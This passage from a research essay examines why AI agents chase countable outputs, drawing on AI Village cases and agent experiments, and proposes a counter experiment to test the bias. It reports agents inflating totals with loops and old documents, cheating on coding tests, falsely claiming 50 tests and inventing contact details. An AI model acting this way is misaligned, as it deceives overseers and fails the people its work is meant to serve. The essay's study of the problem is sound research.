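Each model tried each task only once, and the exact figures are not very stable. Luna's overall success rate was 34.3 percent on the first set of tasks and 55.2 percent on the second. But in both sets, all six models did worse on the ordered tasks.

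In many of the failures, the agent put the mug down without heating it. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. It could put the object down with one command, but the required change would take several. The researchers asked each model for its next action with the full goal, such as "put a heated mug on the side table", and again with a shorter goal, such as "heat a mug", keeping everything else the same.

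Under the full goal, JEV assigned 63.8 percent of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6 percent to actions that led towards the required change. Under the shorter goal, it assigned them 2.5 and 77.6 percent. The other five models shifted in the same direction.

Part of this shift was inevitable, because a model that only has to heat a mug has no reason to put it on a table. The result still shows that the models could usually find the required step, but not why they preferred the other one. Liu and colleagues attribute the preference to ease, but the command for putting the mug down also names both objects in the goal, whereas "go to microwave" names neither. They cite earlier work in which decision models favoured commands that mentioned the task's objects. Replacing the names in the commands with codes would show how much the names affect the models' choice.

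The general hint "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" made little difference, changing success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. The researchers then added a worked example about heating a mug before placing it on a table. With the example, Qwen's success rate, measured from its first token, rose from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. GPT Decisions rose from 20.8 to 32.1 percent and JEV from 19.0 to 24.1 percent, but Luna hardly changed and Decider fell from 89.7 to 85.3 percent. Since the example described almost the same task as some of the tests, the remaining failures are more surprising than the improvements. Liu and colleagues think splitting the goal into ordered steps would be more promising.

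Qwen and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so they chose without first working through the problem in text. A model that reasons might notice the correct order. The tasks were also small, with at most 30 actions, and an agent that put down a cold mug could pick it up again.

The experiment's main limitation as a test of measurability bias is that putting the mug down was quicker than heating it but no easier to count. The result is therefore evidence for a rival explanation of the Village cases, that agents choose whatever they can finish soonest.

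### Why the same models judged better afterwards

The models that overlooked the required steps were better at recognising them in a finished attempt. Liu and colleagues asked each model to rate, from 0 to 1, whether an action had usefully contributed to the goal. They showed the model either the whole attempt or only the part up to that action. The table shows JEV's scores for an attempt at putting a heated mug in a cabinet.

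| Action | Seeing the attempt up to the action | Seeing its immediate result too | Seeing the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug back out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

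Opening the microwave looks pointless until the next step shows its purpose. Immediate feedback made JEV's judgement worse here because it confirmed that the cold mug was in the cabinet, much as "Message sent" confirmed that an email had gone out but not that anyone appreciated it. Seeing the whole attempt helped, but JEV still scored putting the cold mug away higher than going to the microwave.

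JEV's scores also depended on the wording of the question. When JEV could see a whole attempt and was asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, the correct answer was the same for every action, since the attempt had only one outcome. JEV gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

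Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores as an extra reward in training a much smaller model. The trained model completed 82.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks when JEV scored whether each action helped, and 69.3 percent when JEV scored whether the task would succeed. In both cases, JEV's input was the whole attempt. JEV itself had completed only 42.9 percent of the tasks. Training without JEV gave 72.8 percent, but that figure comes from another team's experiments, so the comparison is less reliable.

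This is a promising way to train agents to take necessary steps whose benefits come later. It is less useful to an agent already at work on a task, because it can't see how its attempt will end. The method also requires evidence about the aim in the record of the attempt. The record of a cooking task shows whether the mug was hot, but the record of an email campaign may never show whether anyone became less poor.

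### A key that opened nothing

A useless step can still influence an agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal in a grid of squares in as few moves as possible. In one version, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

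The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts. About 97 percent of its moves were the best available, but 75 percent of the rest went towards the key. The 75 percent figure is less striking than it sounds because it is based on few moves, and some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance.

In a third version, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The agent picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Neither route had an advantage in *v* or *f*, so a consistent preference for the key would be a bias. But the agent might have favoured that side of the grid even without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran a matching grid with no key but don't report how often the agent took the same side. For that grid, they report success, accuracy and how far the routes overlapped.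 The agent reached the goal in 71.4 percent of attempts with the key and 75.5 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has learned about games. A simpler explanation is that the model, which was using low reasoning effort, may have followed its prompt without checking for a door. The prompt included the information that keys open doors and, under the heading "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Unlike the agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed on its ladder, this agent received no reward for taking the key. There was only one key, so the detours don't show an attraction to rising numbers.

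### An agent that set its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) let an agent invent its own goals, whereas the experiments above gave the agent one. The agent used the small model Qwen3-4B, could run code and read or write files, and kept notes in a file between runs. When no user gave it a task, it decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and programs that check for leap years, palindromes, prime numbers and square numbers.

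Most of these programs have answers that another program can check, so the choices fit the idea that training on checkable rewards makes agents prefer checkable work. The programs are also short exercises that appear in many textbooks, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to how common such tasks are in the training data. An agent whose tools are a code interpreter and some files would probably write programs anyway.

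The agent's notes influenced its choices too. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it often chose the same task again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon forgot it. Its choices varied most when it recorded each task with the action taken and the outcome. This supports the suspicion that an agent like o3 may have returned to its spreadsheets because its notes mentioned them.

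Nachkov and colleagues describe what the agent did but didn't measure how often, and they didn't compare countable tasks with uncountable ones. Their study shows that an agent's own choices can be narrow, but several causes could explain this.

### Do language models favour numbers?

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues found quantification fixation in people by changing which of two attributes appeared as a number. No published study appears to have repeated this with language models. The closest, *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), tests whether sales language affects which tools agents choose. Agents often find tools, such as weather services, in public lists where each provider describes its own tool.

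Wang gave two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tool descriptions that differed in one respect. Adding a superlative, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", made nano choose the tool 31 percentage points more often and mini 39 points more often. Adding a checkable specification, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km", worked about as well. The two effects differed by 3.2 points for nano and 0.4 for mini, and either difference could be chance. If these models had a strong general preference for numbers, the specification should have had a larger effect than the superlative.

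Praise also made Nano more likely to choose a tool with a numerical limit too low for the task. It did so 16 percent of the time without praise and 51 percent of the time when the tool's description contained four kinds of praise. But it never chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise the tool received.

With praise, nano's error rate was 80 percent when it had to compare a 300 MB file with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, but 20 percent when it had to compare numbers of email recipients. This resembles the park experiment, in which awkward fractions removed people's preference for the option with the better number. Wang cautions that six applications are too few to establish the cause.

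The study still does not directly test quantification fixation. One description contained a specification that the other lacked, so the models were not choosing between numerical and verbal versions of the same facts.

Models may not share the human measurability bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Only anchoring consistently went in the human direction, and the others almost always went the opposite way. More reasoning didn't reduce anchoring, so it may not remove other effects of numbers either.

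Anchoring may help explain the ten YouTube videos. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that a number in the prompt changed how many errors models reported in a passage. An agent could similarly take a maximum of ten as a hint about how much to produce, even if it had no preference for countable work.

Any test of quantification fixation must also account for models' sensitivity to wording. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the résumés of invented job candidates without changing the relevant facts. Depending on the model, this changed between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of decisions about which of two candidates was better. Writing a grade as a number could therefore change many decisions just by changing the text. Quantification fixation predicts more specifically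 that most of the changes will favour the candidate who is better on the attribute given in numbers.

### A test that separates countability from ease

Researchers could start by asking language models to choose between two interns. They would need to vary the order of the candidates as well as the format of the grades. When Wang's two models saw identical descriptions, they chose the first candidate about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the second in an earlier experiment. A 72-point order effect could easily hide the effect of a number or be mistaken for it.

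A test of agents needs longer tasks. Suppose a charity asks an agent to improve its advice service. One folder contains 40 letters to answer, and another contains 40 web pages to correct. According to the mandate, each finished letter or page helps one family. Each item takes three actions (open, edit and save), and the agent has time for only 40 of the 80 items.

The screen shows a running total of letters answered in half of the runs and of pages corrected in the other half. The agent can open a full log of both kinds of work at any time, so the counter gives it no new information and *f* is the same for both. The two kinds of work also have the same *v*.

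Let *s*₁ be the share of finished items that are letters when the letters have the counter, and *s*₂ the share when the pages have it. The effect of the counter is *s*₁ − *s*₂. If the agent finishes 40 items in each case, and 24 are letters in the first and 18 in the second, the effect is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. An agent that prefers letters or finds them easier will answer more of them in both cases, so the subtraction cancels this tendency out.

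A positive result could still have other causes, so the experiment needs some extra conditions.

| Extra condition | Other explanation it tests | Result that would favour measurability bias |
|---|---|---|
| Show the name of the last finished item instead of a total | The agent attends to whatever changes on the screen | The effect mostly disappears |
| Tell the agent that a coin toss decided which work has the counter | The agent thinks the charity cares more about counted work | The effect remains |
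| Make each counted item take four actions instead of three | The agent prefers quick work | The agent does more of the slower work than it does without a counter |

When both kinds of work are equally valuable, preferring the counted kind does no harm, because the agent helps 40 families either way. The researchers could measure how much value an agent would give up to do counted work by raising the value of the uncounted work. If a counted letter helps one family and the agent becomes indifferent only when an uncounted page helps 1.5, then 1 + *b* = 1.5, and *b* is 0.5 families per item. An unbiased agent would switch to pages as soon as a page helped more families than a letter.

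*DetourBench* (2026), which measures how efficiently agents work, suggests a practical scale. One of its experiments added or withheld a single sentence in 40 problems and ran four models three times on each version, for 960 runs. At that scale, the basic counter experiment would need 1,920 runs if researchers also varied which folder came first, and 3,840 if they also compared reasoning on and off. They should use many different pairs of tasks and check by program that only the counter changes. Chen and Xiao used such a check to remove five of their 510 résumés.

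A version that needs less compute could use Liu and colleagues' method, stopping the agent at a fixed point and comparing the probabilities of its next action when the counter is in each position.

The counter experiment would show whether a visible number attracts an agent, but the Village's agents sometimes kept their own tallies without being shown any. To study this, researchers could remove the counter and let the agent choose between writing 40 short letters and one long guide requiring equal work. The agent could easily count letters but not improvements to the guide. But the letters would also give it 40 natural places to stop, so it might again choose them because it prefers finishing things.

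## Which features of a task make agents prone to it

Nobody has run the counter experiment, so for now comparing cases is the best way to find out what causes measurability bias. The table lists the main cases, including two AI Village contests from 2026, one to break news and one to complete games. "Mixed" means the mandate was to get as many of something as possible, and the agents decided what to include in the total.

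| Case | Aim that was hard to measure | Count | Given or chosen | What suffered | Did correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam War | A South Vietnamese government that could survive | Enemy dead | Chosen by Westmoreland, given to most units | Security and loyalty in the villages | Barely: the hamlet ratings did not replace the body count |
| Village benchmark, July 2025 | A good test of open-ended work | Tests completed | Chosen | Running the tests properly | Partly: agents moved on from documents, but one reported a false total |
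| o3's spreadsheets, 2025 | Whatever goal the staff had set | Perhaps rows | Chosen, if it was a target at all | The assigned goals | Apparently not |
| Poverty emails, October 2025 | Less poverty | Organisations contacted | Chosen, if it was a target at all | Accuracy and correct addresses | Only in December, when the staff banned unsolicited emails |
| Substack, November 2025 | An audience | Subscribers, places with a comment | Chosen | Conversation with other bloggers | No correction reported |
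| Acts of kindness, December 2025 | Pleasing people | Emails sent | Mixed | Confirmation that anyone was pleased | Yes, the emails stopped |
| News contest, February 2026 | Finding important news first | Stories published | Apparently chosen | Judging what was important | Only on the last day |
| Fundraiser, April 2026 | None, since money was close to the aim | Dollars | Given | Reaching human donors | No correction reported |
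| YouTube, May 2026 | Quality | Videos published | Chosen, from an upper limit | Quality | Partly |
| Gaming contest, June 2026 | Impressive play | Games completed | Mixed | Real games | Yes, within two days |
| First-aid website, June 2026 | Less suffering | Topics covered | Not a target | Getting people to visit | Agents admitted the problem but kept adding topics |
| Hall's constitution | Good policy | None | Neither | Time for policy | Not tried |
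| Coding agents with altered tests | A program that meets the specification | Passing tests | Given | The specification | Often, with strict wording or a way to ask for help |

Most of these tasks had several of the suspected features at once, so no single case can show which one mattered. The next table grades the evidence for each feature and proposes a test. "Tested" means an experiment changed only that feature of the task. "Suggested by cases" means the error has appeared in tasks with the feature, and "conjectured" means there is little evidence beyond a plausible mechanism.

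| Feature | Grade | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Output that costs little to repeat | Suggested by cases | Make each repetition slower |
| A number in the mandate | Tested for single answers, suggested by cases for agents | Set the limit at 5, 10 or 20, or leave it out |
| Results that arrive too late | Suggested by cases | Give the same goal for a week and for two months |
| A blocked route to the real aim | Suggested by cases | Open the route in half of the runs |
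| A counter in view | Tested in people, conjectured for agents | Move the counter from one kind of work to another |
| Other agents announcing totals | Tested for which game agents choose, otherwise suggested by cases | Let agents see each other's work without the totals |
| Orders to keep working | Conjectured | Leave out the order in half of the runs |
| No clear sign of being finished | Tested for cheating on code, suggested by cases elsewhere | Name someone who can declare the work done |
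| Memory summaries that keep totals | Conjectured | Compare memory files before and after a rewrite |

### Output that costs little to repeat

Agents reached the largest totals in tasks they could repeat automatically by writing a program. AI Digest's *Compete to report on breaking news before it breaks* describes the news contest in an AI-written summary. On the first day, the agents sent Substack readers hundreds of emails. A staff member told them to look for world news and either post on Substack at most once an hour or publish on GitHub Pages instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 then found it could download documents from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with no limit on speed. By the end of the fourth day, it had reached 837,453 "stories".

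The journal had supplied 37 documents for 4 February. At that rate, Haiku's total would fill more than 60 years of daily issues, so hardly any of it could have been breaking news. The total probably covered decades of issues, included duplicates or was a miscount.

On the last day, the staff asked each agent to pick its five best stories. Haiku admitted it was unsure whether its choices qualified. Gemini 2.5 Pro found that all of its several hundred stories were the same article about a credit card offer. To choose five, the agents had to look at what they had published, which they hadn't needed to do to raise their totals.

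Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took different approaches to this contest. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the staff added the second copy with different software, and the two seemed about equally competent. The second copy passed 100,000 stories. The first found a Canadian Space Agency notice that the Artemis II Moon mission had been postponed, before USA Today and NBC News covered the delay. A fixed preference in the model can't explain this difference. The software might, if it made writing programs more natural, and so might the agents' separate memories.

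The same thing happened in the gaming contest. According to AI Digest, the agents had to beat as many games as they could, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished the text adventure *Zork I* with full marks within 11 minutes. Then agents began running programs that answered sums in a loop. By the third day, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recorded more than two million "completions", and the total was already useless as a measure. At the start of the fourth day, a staff member pointed out that arithmetic was neither impressive nor a video game. By the fifth day, the agents had completed sixteen different games.

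Repeating a task can also take little effort without a loop. AI Digest (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on one day in February, during a week when the agents chose their own goals. They worked four hours a day, so this was one essay every four or five minutes.

Agents don't always choose the output that is easiest to produce. GPT-5.5 published no videos, though it could have made them as easily as the other agents. Opus 4.8 refused to publish the fake translations, even though they were already written. Ease also doesn't explain o3's searches for a lost spreadsheet row, which were slow and tedious.

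### A limit read as a target

The staff told the YouTube agents that the low end of the one-to-ten range was fine, but at least one agent still treated ten videos as its goal. A number in the prompt also changes how many errors models report in a passage, so agents may pursue a numeric target partly because the prompt contains a number.

People who write instructions for agents seem to expect this. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent that breaks household tasks into smaller and smaller steps. The prompt sets a maximum number of levels, adds "This is a BUDGET, not a quota," and tells the agent that it need not break down every step. The wording is sensible, but its presence in a prompt doesn't show that it works.

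A limit is not enough to cause the error. The agents in #best had the same range, and none of them is known to have published ten on the first day. A limit is not necessary either, since no agent is known to have been told to produce 837,453 stories. Sonnet 4.6 apparently made more than forty videos, so it does not seem to have treated ten as its target.

### Late results and blocked routes

Most replies from charities could not arrive before the poverty goal ended, just as an American officer's one-year tour might end before winning over a village showed results.

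Liu and colleagues have some experimental evidence that such delays affect judgement. They took successful attempts at household tasks in which the agent first had to heat, clean or cool something, and used JEV, one of their decision models, to score whether the first step towards doing so had helped. The step's average score was 0.41 when JEV was given the record only up to that point and 0.59 when it was given the whole attempt. The other five models showed the same pattern. The experiment involved no counts, though, so it supports only the claim that models undervalue useful steps before the benefits appear.

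Late results can't explain the coding cases, where agents cheated even though tests reported failures after every submission. They also explain the news contest poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 reported new American sanctions on Iranian shipping and saw the story spread to more than 15 outlets during the contest, so an agent could find out that week whether a story mattered.

In the poverty goal, agents turned to the email campaign because another route was blocked. But in the kindness goal, the news contest and the gaming contest, better routes were open, and some agents were using them.

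The staff have since let agents send emails again. Binksmith says agents must now submit the recipient and text of any outreach to the staff, who approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. The staff introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. An agent can no longer make progress just by writing more emails, but the staff have to judge the value of each one.

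### Counters and other agents' totals

A visible counter seems to matter less than one might expect. In the 2026 fundraiser and in Hall's student legislature, agents could see their dollars or tokens but often did little to increase them. The agents that pursued totals most eagerly often kept count themselves, as Opus 4.5 did when it numbered its acts of kindness.

Even a useful count can make flawed work look sound. In September 2025 the Village's agents ran an experiment on how an AI's personality affects human trust. They wanted 126 responses and got 39. AI Digest reports that the agents then discovered they had never set up the experimental conditions. It was reasonable to want more participants, but without those conditions no number of responses could have answered their question.

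Agents also hear about each other's totals. The agents in #rest congratulated one another on their video counts in May, and agents in the same room ran the arithmetic loops in June. The closest thing to a test is an earlier gaming contest, in August 2025. Tekofsky writes that agents announced which games they were beating, and that others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it tried.

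This shows that announcements can change what agents work on. But copying was a good strategy in that contest, because the aim was to finish many games. Nobody has tested whether hearing totals makes agents care less about quality. In the news contest, some agents kept looking for real scoops while others announced enormous totals, so such announcements don't sway every agent.

### Orders to keep working and no sign of being finished

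The staff told the YouTube agents to work continuously and not to "monitor, wait or sleep". An agent that has no method for improving its videos can still follow this instruction by making another one.

In the messages for the poverty and suffering goals, the staff told agents to work on nothing else until the next goal, unless they eradicated global poverty or suffering. The exception was presumably a joke, but the messages gave no other point at which the work would be finished. The agents working on the suffering goal had a working website after 11 minutes and still had the rest of the five days to work.

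Tekofsky observes that even the better agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Perhaps agents start with sensible work and turn to producing more and more output when they run out of ideas. Researchers could check this by finding the point in each log where an agent stops trying new approaches and comparing how fast its output grows before and after.

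Some agents respond to the pressure to keep going by doing very little. GPT-5.5 kept its videos unpublished for a week, and Claude Fable 5 posted no messages during the suffering goal, despite two automatic reminders. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 instead repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new work. Nobody has run the same goal with and without an order to keep going, so the order's effect is a guess.

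There is better evidence that having a way to finish matters. On the impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for human help. The staff's request for five stories may have worked for a similar reason, because it gave the agents a definite final task that they could not complete by producing more output.

### What memory summaries keep

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months has to summarise its past. According to Binksmith, after every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the software prompts the agent to choose what to remember and write it down. The software adds this note to the agent's memory file and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the file but not the full record. When the file gets too long, the agent shortens it. The staff reject extremely short rewrites and ask agents to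 keep as much as they can.

Kozobarich argues that this process tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. Claude Opus 4.5 described its own memory similarly: "I inherit myself in summary form." Kozobarich writes that within a session, an agent often notices when something doesn't match what it thinks it did, and it can check its action log. After several rewrites, the agent may have only a statement that it has already checked.

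Totals are likely to survive when an agent's notes are shortened between sessions. Suppose an agent notes, "Emailed 12 charities; three addresses were guesses; one reply, a refusal." A shorter version might be "Contacted 12 charities, one replied." In the next session, the agent can raise the count from 12 to 20 without knowing that some addresses were guesses and the only reply was a refusal. This example is invented, but the agents' memories did carry forward Heifer's supposed approval.

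Language models also write the Village's public summaries, which have a similar weakness. The summary of the benchmark goal repeated Opus 4's false claim of 50 tests, and AI Digest's summary of a goal to build a digital museum treats "52+ exhibits" as achieving the goal. The summaries also describe many failures, so they don't show that models keep only flattering totals.

Memory loss can't be the whole explanation. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus 4.1 still made the claim of social proof when its memory contained both that claim and Heifer's refusal. She also reports that o3 invented account details and a fictional person just after receiving an empty memory file. Rewriting a memory can even add doubts. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted some online threads to avoid because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse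 within the simulation".

Agents may lose corrections more easily than goals. Binksmith says that each agent's standing instructions repeat the current goal, while staff send later advice to the group chat. An agent that forgets to note the advice may be left with only the original goal. Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the YouTube goal the day after staff limited uploads to one a day, so it may not have seen the limit before it published ten videos in two days. The Village's transcripts are now available to researchers, who could check this and measure how often agents keep totals and doubts when they rewrite their notes.

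### Four rival explanations

Some agents may have counted their output because they could not do the real task. This explanation fits the first-aid website, whose builders had no good way to attract visitors, and DeepSeek's production guides. It fits the news contest badly, because Haiku had already published a real scoop about an Iranian drone before it turned to old government documents.

An agent can also fail because it doesn't know which step comes next, even when it can do every step. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) examined this in the same simulated household that Liu and colleagues used. JEV always named the correct next subgoal when the task was worded as "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", but only 33 percent of the time when it was worded as "put a clean butterknife in drawer". Its wrong answers always skipped to putting the object in place.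 The paper points out that the second wording names only one action, so the agent has to infer the washing from "clean".

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that 71.6 percent of JEV's household decisions were correct. Giving JEV the correct next subgoal and relevant facts raised this by 21.3 points, but giving it its own answers to the same questions raised it by only 6.4. Most of the improvement therefore depended on someone else knowing what to do. This weakens the idea that JEV put cold mugs on tables simply because it was easy, since it may have misread what the goal required. A mandate like "reduce global poverty" lists no steps, and often nobody is sure of the right ones.

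A preference for easy work explains the widest range of cases: the ten videos, the 52 essays, the thank-you emails, the Federal Register and the arithmetic. It doesn't explain on its own why an agent continues to two million, since stopping would be easier. But an agent that has been ordered to keep working, and always picks the easiest task available, will produce a huge total even if it isn't aiming for one.

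Other agents seem to prefer activity even when it is hard. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes o3 working for weeks through 856 rows of a spreadsheet. On the last day of the poverty goal, several agents struggled to add two spaces to a file, which wasn't easy and didn't raise a total. Hall's agents spent their sessions on amendments. A preference for activity explains these three cases better than measurability bias does, but it doesn't explain well why some agents quit early or publish nothing.

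Obedience to a given number best explains agents that pass tests they have been told to pass, and platoons in the "Best of the Pack" contest. It also partly explains the kindness and gaming totals, because the staff had asked for as many as possible. But the agents then counted emails nobody had appreciated and sums that were not games. Obedience can explain why they wanted a high total, but it leaves open why they lowered the standard for what they counted.

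Given these other explanations, few cases clearly require measurability bias to explain them. The strongest is the agent that called the maximum of ten videos a goal, since neither ease nor activity explains why it would treat reaching ten as an achievement. Even there, the agent may have misread the limit as an instruction.

### Which human causes have a counterpart in agents

Officers in Vietnam had a career incentive to report high body counts, but a Village agent gains nothing from a higher total. The nearest counterpart for the agent is its training. An officer might change his behaviour as soon as the army stopped rewarding body counts, while a habit learned in training could persist under a new mandate.

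Fear of superiors has no clear counterpart among the agents either. DeepSeek answered warnings about idling with reports that it was not idle, but this is not clear evidence of fear, since a model can produce such a report simply in response to the accusation. MACV's headquarters also demanded body counts that nobody had yet made, whereas agents in the Village usually volunteered their totals.

Officers' short tours have a closer equivalent in the Village, where most goals last a week or two and an agent hands over about every 40 actions to a new session that knows the work mainly from notes. An officer who took over a district also inherited reports instead of experience, and totals were among the easiest things to pass on.

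Numbers sway people partly because they are easy to compare. Ease of comparison might affect language models too, but no direct evidence supports this yet, and the small models that Wang tested responded about as much to praise as to a checkable figure.

An agent can also raise a count by repeating a worthless action thousands of times in an afternoon, and its report of the total will still be accurate. Soldiers had no equivalent way to raise a body count. They had to fight, or at least find bodies, which took time and risked lives, or else make the number up.

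### Whether newer models do it less

In a review covering models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Tekofsky reports that agents improved clearly during 2025. Agents from the spring abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets and made up contact lists, while those from the winter stayed on task and coped better with setbacks.

The agents that published ten videos on the first day of the YouTube goal included two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't contradict her report, because they stayed on task, making videos all day and never switching to spreadsheets. They misunderstood what the staff wanted from the task, and an agent that works more steadily can make that mistake faster.

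The bias also matters more as agents get better at programming, because they can produce more output before anyone objects. Opus 4 claimed 50 tests in 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 recorded two million sums in 2026. The larger total doesn't indicate a stronger bias.

Newer agents seem easier to correct. During a debating contest in September 2025, staff repeatedly told the agents to stop documenting supposed software bugs and debate, but according to AI Digest the agents kept documenting them. In June 2026, one message got agents to stop doing arithmetic. The YouTube correction worked less well, since some agents apparently broke the new limit. Both 2026 accounts come from AI-written summaries. It is also easier to see that a sum is not a game than to tell whether a video is good.

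The most capable models may be less prone to the error. In May and June 2026, the agents that ran up totals were mostly in #rest, while those in #best reviewed each other's videos and admitted that nobody was visiting their website. But the two rooms had different goals in June, and agents in #rest may have encouraged each other. One small clue is that Opus 4.7, which moved from #best to #rest between the two goals, began the gaming contest by finishing a real game. A fairer comparison would give the May 2026 message to older and newer models separately, several times each, and have people rate the videos without knowing which model made them.
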